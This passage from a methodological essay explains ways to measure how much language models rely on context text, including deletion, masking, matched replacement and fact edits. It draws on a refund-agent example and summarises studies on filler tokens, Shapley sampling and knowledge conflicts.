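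The researchers used an attribution method to rank the tokens in each film-review sentence by how much they mattered to the model's answer, then altered the top 10 to 50 per cent. They deleted these tokens, replaced them with unknown tokens or mask tokens, or hid them with an attention mask. They also trained other language models to write fluent replacements.

To decide whether an altered sentence was out-of-distribution, they used its negative log-likelihood, $-\log p(x)$, which is high if the model finds a text improbable. They calculated it for 200 original sentences and took the 99th percentile, $q_{0.99}$, as the threshold, with a separate threshold for each version of Gemma. They flagged an altered sentence $x'$ if

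$$-\log p(x') > q_{0.99}$$

The threshold is set so that about 1 per cent of the original sentences exceed it. The table shows the share of altered sentences that also exceed it. The ranges cover three attribution methods and, for the fluent edits, three editing models.

| Change to the important tokens | Flagged, instruction-tuned model | Flagged, fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 19.9–81.4% | 0.3–2.3% |
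| Replaced with unknown tokens | 97.3–99.8% | 0.6–1.8% |
| Replaced with mask tokens | 93.3–98.5% | 0.0–0.5% |
| Hidden with an attention mask | 62.6–80.9% | 0.0–0.1% |
| Replaced with fluent text | 1.3–10.9% | 0.4–2.0% |

Mask tokens were among the worst choices for the instruction-tuned model, although they had been among the best for BERT. The rate for deletion depended heavily on which words the attribution method selected, so a single figure isn't enough to rank it.

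The threshold measures surprise, which is only a rough guide to unnaturalness. A model gives a very low probability to a token it almost never encountered in training, so one unknown token may be enough to push a short sentence over the threshold. Crossing the threshold doesn't show how much the token affects the model's answer. An attention mask leaves the text unchanged, so the sentences it pushed over the threshold must have become harder to predict when words were hidden. This is partly because hiding words removes information. For example, "City" is harder to predict when "York" is hidden in "New York City".

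The low rates for the fine-tuned model are also ambiguous. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh attribute them to fine-tuning on a classification task, which they say makes a model less sensitive to changes in style. The altered sentences may therefore have been just as unlike the model's training data, even though its likelihoods no longer reflected the difference.

The form of blanking could also determine which attribution method appeared best. For each sentence, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh ranked the methods by how few tokens had to be changed before the model's label flipped, then calculated the rank correlation between different types of change. For the fine-tuned model, all types of change gave similar rankings. For the instruction-tuned model, the rankings were similar only among the three editing models, and correlations involving deletion, unknown tokens, mask tokens or attention masks were low.

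Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh think out-of-distribution inputs are the likely cause, but other features of the experiment may have contributed. They trained all three editing models in a similar way and told each which label to aim for, so some agreement between the editors is unsurprising. The target labels also make the editors' output closer to a counterfactual edit than to a neutral replacement. The attribution methods also differed little on the instruction-tuned model. With one of the editors, the methods had to change an average of 40.8 to 44.7 per cent of the tokens in the film reviews, compared with 44.8 per cent for tokens chosen at random. Small disturbances can easily change the ranking of methods that perform so similarly.

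### Empty tokens can affect the answer

Meaningless placeholders can change a model's answers. In *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025) added between 16 and 8,192 filler tokens to multiple-choice questions, just before the final "Answer:". They tried spaces, line breaks, tabs, full stops, dashes and padding tokens. The best type and number of fillers raised the accuracy of the smallest model, SmolLM2-1.7B, by up to 12.4 percentage points. Jang and colleagues suggest that the extra positions give the model more room for computation before it answers.

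Other fillers reduced accuracy. More than 64 padding tokens reduced it severely in every model except Llama-3.1-8B, which has no dedicated padding token and uses its end-of-text token instead. With more than 1,024 fillers of any type, accuracy almost always fell to between 20 and 30 per cent, about the same as guessing on four-option questions.

Larger models can benefit from fillers too, depending on their position. Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found that fillers between the question and the answer raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on systems of equations from 31 to 61 per cent, while fillers before the question didn't help. In the refund conversation, the search result comes between the customer's request and the agent's reply. Replacing it with a page of dots could therefore affect the reply both by removing the policy and by giving the model extra positions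 for computation.

Mask tokens can lower accuracy even in models trained on them. In *Masks Can Be Distracting*, Piskorz, Pinneri and colleagues (2026) studied diffusion language models, which are trained to write by filling in masked positions. They gave the models a task that could be learned only from examples in the context, and added extra masks after the question. Accuracy fell by up to 23 points for the base version of one model, LLaDA, and up to 27 points for its instruction-tuned version. When they replaced the extra masks with dots, the losses were at most 3 and 10 points, respectively.

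For the base version, a possible explanation is that training rarely included a long intact text followed by a long run of masks. An input can therefore be unfamiliar because of the number and arrangement of its tokens, even if the model has seen each one many times. Dream, a diffusion model built from an ordinary next-token model, was less sensitive, losing 6 to 8 points with about 20 extra masks. Dots had a similar effect.

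An evaluator can estimate the disturbance by blanking other text as well. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) replaced 5 to 20 per cent of the tokens in a passage with zero vectors and measured how much less likely the correct next token became. They tested six small models on two datasets, blanking either the tokens that an attribution method ranked as most influential or random tokens. The drop from blanking random tokens was 13 to 30 per cent as large as the drop from blanking the tokens chosen by the best attribution method. Some of the drop for random tokens reflects the information they contained, and some may come from the zero vectors themselves. An evaluator who blanks only the policy page has no figure for comparison and might attribute the whole effect to the policy.

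### The dispute over length

Attention masks have a particular problem when the hidden text is long, and this problem led to the conflicting results on context length mentioned earlier. The dispute is whether models do worse on long inputs because of their length or because of the content of the added text.

*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (October 2025) first put up to 30,000 tokens of essays between the information needed to solve a problem and the question. With 30,000 tokens added, Llama-3.1-8B could still repeat the problem word for word for 970 of 1,000 questions from MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, but its accuracy fell by 24.2 per cent. The essays might have distracted the model, so the next experiments replaced them with whitespace and then hid the additional tokens with an attention mask.

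With 30,000 tokens masked, Llama still lost between 19.6 and 50 points on four tasks covering arithmetic, general knowledge and programming, and Mistral-7B lost between 7.9 and 34. The paper concludes that input length alone reduces performance, even without distraction.

One of the paper's own results fits this explanation poorly. On the programming task, masking lowered Llama's score by 50 points, while the same amount of visible whitespace lowered it by only 19.4. If length caused the drop and the mask only removed distractions, masking should have done no more harm than whitespace.

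*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (November 2026) tested whether the mask itself was harmful. Each context contained one fact, such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and ended with a question about it. Neutral filler surrounded the fact and consisted of random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. The experiment compared visible filler with masked filler, keeping the total length and the position of the fact the same.

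Qwen2.5-1.5B answered correctly in 96 to 99 per cent of cases when 32,000 tokens of filler were visible, but in only 48 to 54 per cent when the same filler was masked. For the random numbers, the median drop in the probability of the correct answer was 0.4 per cent with visible filler and 70 per cent with masked filler.

The proposed explanation is the gap in position numbers. In ordinary training text, these numbers are consecutive. After a long mask, the model has to connect two pieces of text that are thousands of positions apart, with nothing visible between them. Masking a few function words leaves only short gaps, which is probably why it did less damage than deletion in the experiment by Yang and colleagues.

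The newer study doesn't dispute the original measurements. When it repeated the masking experiment on MMLU with two other models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy fell by 11 to 18 points at 30,000 masked tokens. The studies disagree about how much of this loss comes from length and how much from the mask.

A shorter test on MMLU compared several types of filler on Qwen2.5-1.5B:

| Filler, 4,096 tokens | Accuracy on MMLU |
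|---|---|
| None | 59.1% |
| Visible neutral text | 57.5% |
| Masked text | 53.9% |
| Visible whitespace | 36.0% |

Masking again did more harm than neutral text, but whitespace did by far the most. Whitespace did no harm at 2,048 tokens, so a test on short inputs could miss the problem. The harm from whitespace also weakens another argument that length itself lowers accuracy. The 2025 paper had put whitespace before both the information and the question, which kept the two adjacent, and accuracy still fell by up to 20 points. The distance between them therefore can't be the only cause, but the loss could be due to the whitespace rather than the length.

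Neither study settles whether length harms reasoning. The large difference between visible and masked filler comes from a single synthetic retrieval task and a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Masking did much less harm to the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B. The newer study tested no model above 3 billion parameters, apart from a 7-billion-parameter one in the MMLU experiment. On MMLU it didn't test visible neutral filler beyond about 4,000 tokens, so it can't show how much of the loss at 30,000 tokens comes from the gap.

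The case against using a long mask as a neutral baseline is stronger. If an evaluator hides a 30,000-token tool output and the agent's answers get worse, the gap itself may have caused some of the loss, and the evaluator would then overestimate how much the agent relies on the output. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* recommends that studies of length add a condition with visible neutral text in the same positions, which would help here too. The problem is probably much smaller in the refund example, because masking a one-page policy would leave a gap of only several hundred tokens.

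## Replacing the text with comparable text

Matched replacement swaps the target text for natural text of the same kind and length that lacks the information being tested. The position numbers have no gap, and the agent still sees an ordinary search result. But the evaluator must choose the new text, and a single choice can mislead. For example, one delivery page might mention returns while another does not. Averaging over several replacements reduces this problem.

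Let $C[t']$ be the context with the text $t'$ in place of the target text, and let $q(t')$ be the probability of drawing $t'$ as the replacement. The average distribution over answers $a$ is

$$\bar p(a \mid Q) = \sum_{t'} q(t')\; p(a \mid Q, C[t'])$$

Reliance is then the distance between the original distribution and $\bar p$. This applies the marginalisation from the 2021 comparison to a whole text. Researchers also apply marginalisation to a model's reasoning steps and internal activations.

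No one can sum over every possible page, so the evaluator draws $k$ replacements, samples $m$ answers with each and pools the results. If $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of the refusal rate between replacements and $\sigma_w^2$ is the average variance between answers to the same prompt, the standard error of the pooled rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{km}}$$

Sampling more answers per page reduces only the second term, so 20 pages with five answers each give a more precise estimate than one page with 100 answers. The evaluator should also look at the rate for each page, because opposite effects can cancel. If the agent originally refuses half the time, and half of the replacements make it always refuse while the other half make it never refuse, the average doesn't change.

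*Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to single words, using BERT's predictions for each gap as the distribution $q$. In one example, a classifier gave "It's also, clearly, great fun" a 0.979 probability of being positive. The second comma should hardly matter, but replacing it with a padding token lowered the probability to 0.890. Replacing it with "a" gave 0.977. Replacing it with "not" gave 0.457, but BERT assigned "not" a probability of only 0.002, so it had little effect on the average. Across 500 explanations, words that the dataset labelled as neutral scored 0.053 on average with this method and 0.175 with padding tokens.

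### Choosing the distribution

The distribution $q$ determines which properties of the page stay the same. In this table, each row keeps the properties in the rows above it and adds one.

| Property kept | Example for the policy page | What still changes |
|---|---|---|
| Length | A page of random words | Language, layout, subject and source |
| Format | An article about gardening, laid out as a search result | Subject and source |
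| Domain | Another retailer's page about delivery | The shop and the refund policy |
| Source | The same shop's page about delivery | The topic of the page and the refund policy |
| Fit with the rest of the prompt | A refund policy written to suit the rule and the order record | Only what the rest of the prompt leaves open |

The test measures the combined effect of every property that the target text has and the replacement lacks. If random words replace the policy page, refusals could drop because the agent needed the 30-day limit or because the nonsense confused it. If the shop's delivery page replaces the policy page instead, a drop is easier to attribute to the missing policy.

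Using two of these replacements can help separate the explanations. Suppose refusals fall by 60 percentage points with random words and by 50 with the delivery page. The 10-point difference reflects properties that the delivery page keeps and the random words lack, such as readable language and the shop's name.

Methods lower in the table produce more natural prompts but remove less information. In the last row, a replacement can fit the prompt so well that it contains the information the evaluator wanted to remove.

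### Conditional or independent replacements

Researchers disagree about whether the replacement should depend on the rest of the input. Much of the debate concerns Shapley values for classifiers, which require the model's output for every subset of the inputs. The earlier refund example used deletion to get these outputs, but the missing inputs can also be filled in. Let $f$ be the model, $x_S$ the inputs that stay and $x'$ the replacements for the others. Conditional sampling draws replacements that fit the inputs that stay, while independent sampling ignores those inputs:

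$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p(x' \mid x_S)}\big[f(x_S, x')\big], \qquad v_{\text{ind}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p(x')}\big[f(x_S, x')\big]$$

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue for independent sampling. Their example is a function that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns the first. In the data, the two inputs are always equal, and each value is equally common. When both are 1, the average output is 0.5 if neither input is known. If only the second is known, conditional sampling sets the first to 1 as well, so the output rises to 1. The second input therefore adds 0.5 if it is revealed before the first and nothing if it is revealed after. Averaging over the two orders gives it a Shapley value of 0.25, although the function does not use it, whereas independent sampling gives it a value of zero.

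Their general argument comes from causal inference. Observing that one input has a certain value can reveal something about the others, but setting it by hand can't. In their notation, which uses Judea Pearl's do-operator for setting a value,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big]$$

where $Y$ is the model's output and $X_{\bar S}$ stands for the inputs outside $S$, drawn from their usual distribution. In the same way, an evaluator who types an order record into a prompt doesn't change the shop's refund policy.

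Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, object that independent sampling combines values that never occur together, so it tests the model on inputs where training did not shape its behaviour. They demonstrated this with artificial data in which each case was 20 numbers. In normal cases, all the numbers were close to 0 or all were close to 1. In outliers, the first five were close to one of these values and the rest were close to the other. They trained a detector that identified every outlier correctly, then checked whether the five highest Shapley values went to the five unusual numbers. With independent sampling, a quarter of the explanations were wrong when the data had very little noise, and two thirds were wrong at the highest noise level. The mixed inputs looked like outliers, so the detector reacted to the mixing as well as to the original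 numbers. Conditional sampling made far fewer errors.

The two sides also disagree about what an explanation should measure, as Frye and colleagues' second experiment shows. They trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it to depend less on the person's sex. The new model made the same predictions in 98.5 per cent of cases, but the importance of sex fell to zero under independent sampling and stayed about the same under conditional sampling. Frye and colleagues see the zero as misleading, because the model could still get the same information from related inputs. Janzing and colleagues take importance to mean the effect of changing an input, and changing the entry for sex no longer had any effect.

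*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) describes the difference as a choice between breaking the dependencies among inputs and letting those dependencies have an effect. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) rejects the argument for independent sampling because it ignores how features influence one another in the real world. But *cc-Shapley* (2026) warns that explanations based only on observed correlations can make irrelevant features look important. The last two papers propose methods that use causal knowledge about the features. These methods are hard to apply to prompts because an evaluator rarely knows fully how the parts influence one another.

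Reliance, as defined at the start, concerns what happens when only the target text changes. This is closer to the question Janzing and colleagues ask, but unfamiliar inputs remain a problem. A reasonable compromise is to match the replacement to the prompt in every respect except the information being tested. For the refund agent, the replacement could be another refund page from the same shop that covers the condition of returned goods but gives no time limit. This page fits the search, and its lack of a time limit doesn't depend on the order record.

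### When the replacement restores the missing fact

Suppose the evaluator instead asks a language model to write a page that fits the gap. The prompt mentions a published refund policy and an online order for headphones, and 30-day limits are common in retail, so many of the new pages will probably state a 30-day limit. When a page does, the agent refuses for the same reason as before.

If a share $r$ of the replacements restates the fact, and replacements without it lower the refusal rate by $\delta$, the measured effect is

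$$(1 - r)\,\delta$$

As before, the agent refuses with probability 0.95 when it sees the limit and 0.10 when it doesn't, so $\delta$ is 0.85. If 80 per cent of the generated pages restate the limit, the measured effect is 0.17. Discarding those pages brings it back to 0.85. Drawing more pages without discarding any would only give a more precise estimate of 0.17.

*Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui et al., 2021) found the same problem in input marginalisation. When the researchers hid "stepping" in a review that called a film "a good stepping stone" for its director, BERT gave the word a probability of 0.9793. The average over replacements therefore came almost entirely from the original sentence, and the word's importance score was close to zero. The score stayed near zero when the researchers randomised the weights of the classifier's final layer three times, so it reflected how predictable the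 word was and not how the classifier used it.

Pham and colleagues also questioned the evidence for marginalisation. Kim and colleagues had evaluated it by replacing the words it ranked highest with BERT's suggestions and measuring how quickly the classifier's confidence fell. This test favoured marginalisation because both used the same kind of replacement. On film reviews, marginalisation scored 0.492 and deletion 0.507, where lower is better. When the test deleted words instead, deletion scored 0.424 and marginalisation 0.473.

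On four other measures, including agreement with human annotations, Pham and colleagues found no evidence that marginalisation was better than deleting one word at a time. Removing a single word usually changes a sentence so little that there may be little unnaturalness to correct. Natural replacements helped more when a method removed about half of the words at once. They consistently improved one such method, LIME, in tests that retrained the classifier without the words ranked as important, but did not improve its agreement with human annotations. These results give some support to using natural replacements for long passages, but they come from short texts and BERT classifiers. They also fit poorly with the low accuracy of marginalisation in the 2021 comparison by Hase and colleagues.

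In *Finding Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet (2024) tested replacements on models whose task had a known solution. He trained a small network to recognise correctly nested sequences of round and square brackets, then removed pairs of brackets to see which pairs affected the output most. A good method should rank the pairs that belong together highest. A score of 1 means the method always did so, and random rankings score about 0.5.

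| Replacement for the two brackets | Score |
|---|---|
| Zero vectors | 0.684 |
| Brackets drawn one by one, by overall frequency | 0.822 |
| Brackets drawn together, independently of the rest | 0.938 |
| Brackets drawn to fit the rest of the sequence | 0.956 |
| The other type of bracket, by a fixed rule | 1.000 |

In this test, the choice between conditional and independent sampling mattered much less than avoiding zero vectors. The fixed rule did best, but its designer already knew the structure of the language. Jumelet could also sample from the true distribution of the sequences, while an evaluator of a chat model can only approximate the distribution of possible policy pages.

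### Three recent controls

Adding an arm with comparable but unrelated text to a deletion test also shows how much of the difference comes from the specific content. In three studies from 2026, this arm changed the interpretation of the result.

Ovcharov (2026), in *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, measured how far the worked examples in few-shot prompts moved a model's internal state. These prompts were five to eight times as long as prompts without examples, so he also replaced the examples with random tokens of the same total length. On a news classification task with 12 open models, random text moved the internal state 11 to 79 per cent as far as real examples did.

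The share of the movement that random text also produced was highest for Llama 3.3 70B, the only model that did worse with examples on both of the study's tasks. Examples moved its state by 0.319 and random text moved it by 0.252, which left 0.067 for the content. Across ten models, the total movement did not predict how much the examples helped, but the difference between the two movements did, with a rank correlation of 0.65. The correlation fell to 0.50 when the model with the largest difference was excluded.

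Ovcharov interprets the movement caused by random text as the effect of length. But random tokens differ from examples in vocabulary and grammar as well as content, and a model might react strongly to them because they are strange. Subtracting this movement from the one caused by examples also treats the two as parts of a sum, although they may point in different directions. The study measured internal states instead of answers, so its figures are not estimates of reliance.

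Farmanfarmaian (2026), in *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, used coherent but off-topic text. He gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model a competition mathematics problem and four earlier attempts at solving it, all with wrong answers. In the main experiment, the model answered correctly 15.5 per cent of the time, compared with 27.7 per cent when it saw only the problem. The wrong solutions may have misled it.

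A second run added a placebo condition, in which the four attempts came from other problems. Farmanfarmaian chose attempts of similar length and excluded any whose answer was correct for the current problem.

| Text shown with the problem | Accuracy in the second run |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 29.1% |
| Four wrong solutions to the same problem | 17.3% |
| Four solutions to other problems | 12.7% |

The off-topic solutions lowered accuracy by 16.4 percentage points (95 per cent interval 9.1 to 24.1). Accuracy was 4.5 points higher with wrong solutions to the right problem than with off-topic ones, but this difference could be chance (interval −1.8 to 11.8). Solutions can do harm without concerning the problem, so the loss of accuracy with wrong solutions is weak evidence that their reasoning misled the model.

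The model did use relevant content in a separate test, where the answer was the sum of two numbers, each found in a different wrong attempt. It answered correctly in 76.7 per cent of cases with the attempts and in none without them. This kind of check, called a positive control, shows that the experiment can detect when a text is useful.

*The Copy Ceiling* (O'Hare, 2026) used replacement text from the same source as the original. O'Hare's system answers questions by retrieving entries from a reference corpus of about 8,100 concepts. The study compared the retrieved text with four altered versions, using a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model and a set of 57 questions, and a judge model scored the answers from 0 to 5. The last column gives the average share of relevant concept names that a simple text search found in each version.

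| Text added to the prompt | Gain over no context | Share of names present |
|---|---|---|
| The retrieved entries | +0.81 | 0.86 |
| The same entries with the sentences shuffled | +0.75 | 0.86 |
| The same entries with the main names masked | +0.75 | 0.18 |
| Entries retrieved for a different question | +0.63 | 0.29 |
| Random sections from unrelated entries | +0.60 | 0.17 |

Every version scored higher than no context. On the questions where both arms produced an answer, the retrieved entries scored only 0.15 points higher than entries for a different question (interval −0.13 to 0.45). The study therefore did not establish that the specific content mattered, although the interval is also consistent with a benefit of almost half a point. The retrieved entries scored 0.61 points higher than either kind of unrelated text on the 24 questions about the most obscure topics and slightly lower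 on the other 33, but neither result remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

The answers without context came from an earlier run with a lower initial length limit, so the gains in the table are less certain than comparisons among the five versions, which all ran under the same limits.

Unrelated text lowered accuracy in Farmanfarmaian's study and raised scores in O'Hare's. A researcher who had only deleted text would have attributed the drop to the incorrect solutions and the gain to the retrieved facts. But the unrelated text wasn't a neutral baseline in either study. Farmanfarmaian's off-topic solutions contained answers the model could copy, and O'Hare's unrelated entries contained some of the relevant names.

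### How replacements fail

The most direct failure is leakage, where the replacement still contains the information being tested. O'Hare chose entries for a different question that shared none of the main concepts, yet 43 of the 56 blocks contained at least one of the relevant names, and one contained three quarters of them. Leakage makes the model appear to rely on the original text less than it does. A delivery page could have the same effect if it ended with a reminder that customers have 30 days to return an item.

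A text search can find exact repetitions. To catch paraphrases, the evaluator can give a model only the replacement and ask how long customers have to request a refund. The model might answer correctly from general knowledge, so the evaluator can also ask the question without the page to get a baseline. *The Intrusion Pathway* filtered its long irrelevant passages for words and meanings related to the subject or the answer. Such filters reduce leakage, but they also make the replacement less like the original and more likely to seem out of place.

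The replacement text can also have its own effect. In one example, *The Intrusion Pathway* shows how different sentences before "The capital of Germany is" change the logit (the raw score that the model converts into a probability) of "Berlin".

| Text before the question | Change in the score of "Berlin" |
|---|---|
| "Calculator." | −0.2 |
| "Computers are useful." | −1.1 |
| A longer sentence about computers | −2.3 |
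| "The capital of France is Paris." | +1.8 |

If all other words' scores stayed the same, a change of −1.1 would divide the odds of "Berlin" by three and a change of +1.8 would multiply them by six. The sentence about France doesn't contain the answer, but it demonstrates the task. Text on a related topic can therefore help the model while text on an unrelated topic distracts it, so neither is a neutral replacement. The random word had the smallest effect in this example, but it was also the shortest text.

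To measure this effect separately, the evaluator can keep the policy page and add the delivery page as an extra search result. The agent still has the refund limit, so any change in refusals comes from the added page. Because the context is now longer and the two pages may interact, a change is a warning that the delivery page may be distracting the agent, but its size can't be used as an exact correction. The evaluator can also compare several replacement pages, since a distraction specific to one page should not appear with the others.

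A third problem is that the replacement text can conflict with the rest of the context. If a search for the refund policy returns delivery times, the agent might refuse because it has no policy, as it might after a deletion. A page from another retailer could also raise doubts if it names the wrong shop. The answer may then change because the parts of the context don't match, as with the outlier detector in the experiment by Frye and colleagues.

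A simple check is to read a sample of the answers. If the agent often says that the page is irrelevant or that the policy is missing, the test is partly measuring its response to the mismatch. The evaluator can then switch to the refund page that gives no time limit and see whether the result holds. An agent can notice a mismatch without mentioning it, so a lack of such comments is only weak evidence that it noticed nothing.

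Finally, the model may copy from the replacement. In Farmanfarmaian's study, 104 of the 192 wrong answers given with the placebo matched an answer in one of the unrelated solutions. The refund agent might similarly take "five working days" from a delivery page and promise a refund within that time. A measure that compares whole answers would count this as reliance on the policy page, although the phrase came from the page that replaced it.

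Some matches occur by chance or through common mistakes, so the match rate needs a baseline. When the prompt contained only the problem, 37 per cent of the Qwen model's wrong answers on one set of competition problems, and 51 per cent on another, matched one of the wrong solutions left out of the prompt. When the prompt included those solutions, the figures were 85 and 89 per cent.

Varying a detail in the replacement gives stronger evidence of copying. Farmanfarmaian moved the final answers of the wrong solutions into a separate field and changed only the values there. The model gave the new values 6.8 percentage points more often when the field showed them than when it showed the original answers (interval 2.3 to 11.8). Hiding the values did not measurably improve accuracy, but the same answers often remained elsewhere in the solutions. For the refund agent, the evaluator could use versions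 of a delivery page that list three, five or eight working days. If the times the agent promises change to match the page, it is copying, and the evaluator should either remove the numbers or measure only whether the agent refuses.

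## Editing what a retrieved document says

The last of the four changes keeps the policy page but changes one fact on it, raising the limit from 30 days to 60. The order is 45 days old, so an agent that follows the edited page should now pay the refund. Deletion, blanking and replacement show whether the answer changes, but an edit also lets the tester predict what the new answer should be.

The procedure has three steps.

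1. Ask the question without the document, several times, and record what the model answers from memory.
2. Change the fact that supports the answer, so that the document supports a different answer.
3. Ask again with the edited document, and count how often the model gives the new answer.

This share is the adoption rate. If $a'$ is the answer that the edited text supports and $C'$ is the context with the edited text in it,

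$$\text{adoption rate} = p(a' \mid Q, C')$$

A rate measured under only one condition needs a comparison, so how often the model gives an answer with the edited text should be compared with how often it gives the same answer with the original text.

### Adoption and dependence

The adoption rate measures how often a model follows a new claim, which is different from how much its original answer depended on the original text. Either can be high while the other is low, as in these invented figures for two questions to the refund agent.

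| Question and edit | Original answer, page present | Original answer, page deleted | New answer, page edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can I return these after 45 days? (limit changed from 30 to 60 days) | 95% | 94% | 96% |
| What does a return label cost? (price changed from $4.35 to $4,350) | 97% | 3% | 12% |

On the first question, the agent usually adopts the edited limit, but deleting the policy has almost no effect because the agent defaults to 30 days without it. On the second, the agent can't produce the price of a label on its own, so its correct answer depends almost entirely on the page. But it rarely repeats the edited price of $4,350, because it treats that figure as a mistake. If the evaluator had changed the price to $5.35 instead, the agent would probably have adopted it often as well.

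A shop needs the deletion result if it wants to take the page down, and the adoption rate if it is worried that someone might tamper with the page.

Current models can know a fact well and still give the false answer that a document states. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked five models 450 questions about films, books and similar subjects, each after a single sentence that stated a false answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6 per cent. Even for the third of subjects with the most Wikipedia readers, four of the five models followed the sentence in 94 to 99 per cent of cases, and the fifth, Llama 4 Maverick, did so in 72 per cent. On facts this well known, deleting a document that confirms the right answer would usually leave the model's answer unchanged, so the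 test would show no reliance on the document.

### From swapped names to coherent passages

Early studies found that models often ignored edited documents, while later studies found that models followed them almost every time. Much of the difference comes from how well the researchers made the edits.

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) trained T5, an older language model from Google, to answer questions from one retrieved passage. They selected questions whose answer was a person, date, number, organisation or place, and replaced every mention of that answer in the passage with another of the same type. In one edited passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan, rather than Germany, in 1917. When asked whom the country fought in the First World War, the model still answered "Germany".

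They tested only questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage. If $p_o$ is the share of original answers after the swap and $p_s$ the share of substitute answers, the memorisation ratio is

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

On one test set, the model gave the original answer 17 per cent of the time and the substitute 47 per cent, so the original made up 27 per cent (17 / 64) of the answers that matched either one. On questions that resembled the training data, this share rose from under 15 per cent for the smallest model to at least 50 per cent for the largest.

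The ratio leaves out the other 36 per cent of answers, which matched neither name. Longpre and colleagues read 40 of these answers and found that the model had made up nearly half. For example, an edited passage stated that the restaurant name "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile", and the model answered "the oiled bird". Low adoption of the substituted name does not always mean that the model relied on memory, so evaluators should report the shares of answers that match the original name, the substituted name and neither.

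Some of the edits were also poor. The researchers graded samples by hand and found that the new name fitted the sentence grammatically in 84 per cent of cases, compared with 98 per cent for the original passages. When they looked for the answer in the edited passages, they picked the intended one only 82 per cent of the time, so even a careful reader would not have adopted the intended answer every time.

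The model's training mattered too. In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022) repeated the swap with a model trained on 100 retrieved passages per question, which contained the right answer 89 per cent of the time. When they changed the answer in all 100 passages, the memorisation ratio was 3.6 per cent. It was 1.5 per cent when the same model saw a single passage, so the low ratio did not require many agreeing passages. They conclude that models rarely fall back on memory if the passages they saw in training usually contained the answer.

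Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, argued that swapping names leaves clues to the original. If a passage says that London is the capital of the USA and has the Washington Monument, the monument still points to Washington. They therefore had ChatGPT write new passages from scratch:

1. Ask the model a question without any documents, and have it give both an answer and the background that supports it.
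2. Choose a different answer, and have ChatGPT write a passage that supports it.
3. Use a separate classifier to check that each text really supports its answer. In a manual check of 200 examples, the classifier was right 99 per cent of the time.
4. Show the model its own background text and ask again. If its answer changes, its memory was not firm, so drop the question.

The models then chose between the remembered answer, the new answer and "uncertain". When Xie and colleagues used swapped names, the models tended to keep their remembered answers, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and PaLM 2. When every passage was newly written and contradicted the remembered answer, the memorisation ratio on the PopQA question set was 3.7 per cent for ChatGPT and 8.9 per cent for GPT-4. Six of the eight models were below 5 per cent, and the highest, PaLM 2, was at 15.8 per cent. The same models took both versions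 of the test, so a difference between older and newer models can't explain the results.

Coherence may not explain the whole gap, however, because the new passages also contain more evidence. In one, the town of Néma is the capital of the Kingdom of France, a government website lists it as such, and the royal palace is there. This is closer to forging a document than to editing one fact. In another test, ChatGPT was given its own background text next to the contradicting passage and chose the new answer 56.7 per cent of the time. The rate fell to 18.8 per cent when the researchers cut the contradicting passage down to its bare answer.

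The models Jeripity Venkata tested almost always adopted what a single bare sentence said. Such a sentence contains no leftover clues to the true answer, so his results suggest that supporting detail matters less when nothing in the context disagrees. His models were also about three years newer than those in the other study, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of detail.

Adoption may also depend on whether the remembered answer was right. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Tug-of-War Between Knowledge*, found that ChatGPT's memorisation ratio on Natural Questions was 18 per cent when its memory was correct and the documents were false, but 51 per cent when its memory was wrong and the documents were true. They compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill to overestimate their ability. Only ChatGPT showed such a large gap, and six of the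 other seven models showed a small one in the opposite direction. ChatGPT had also written the false documents, which may have made it more likely to accept them than the true ones. Either way, how often a model adopts false edits may not predict how readily it accepts a correction.

### How far the new value is from the expected one

In both of these designs, an edit either contradicts the model or doesn't, but Wu, Wu and Zou varied the size of the contradiction in *ClashEval* (2024). They collected 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, recent news, years, names and places, each with a document that contained the answer. For doses, records and news, they multiplied the correct number by each of ten factors between 0.1 and 10. They moved years by up to a century in either direction. They altered names to three degrees, changing Bob Green to Rob Greene in the mildest version, Bilgorn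 Grevalle in the next and Blob Lawnface in the most extreme.

The model adopted the edited value less often when that value was further from the answer it gave without a document, and when it was more confident in that answer, as measured by the probability of the answer's tokens. For every 10-percentage-point increase in that probability, adoption dropped by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject.

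The average adoption rate therefore depends on which edits the evaluator tests. The refund agent may often adopt the page's limit when it is changed to 60 or 90 days, but rarely when it is changed to 3,000 or 9,000 days. Reporting the rate for each value avoids this problem.

Wu and colleagues also tested the reverse case, in which the document was right and the model's memory was wrong.

| Model | Followed a wrong document when its memory was right | Followed a right document when its memory was wrong |
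|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40% | 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 49% | 86% |
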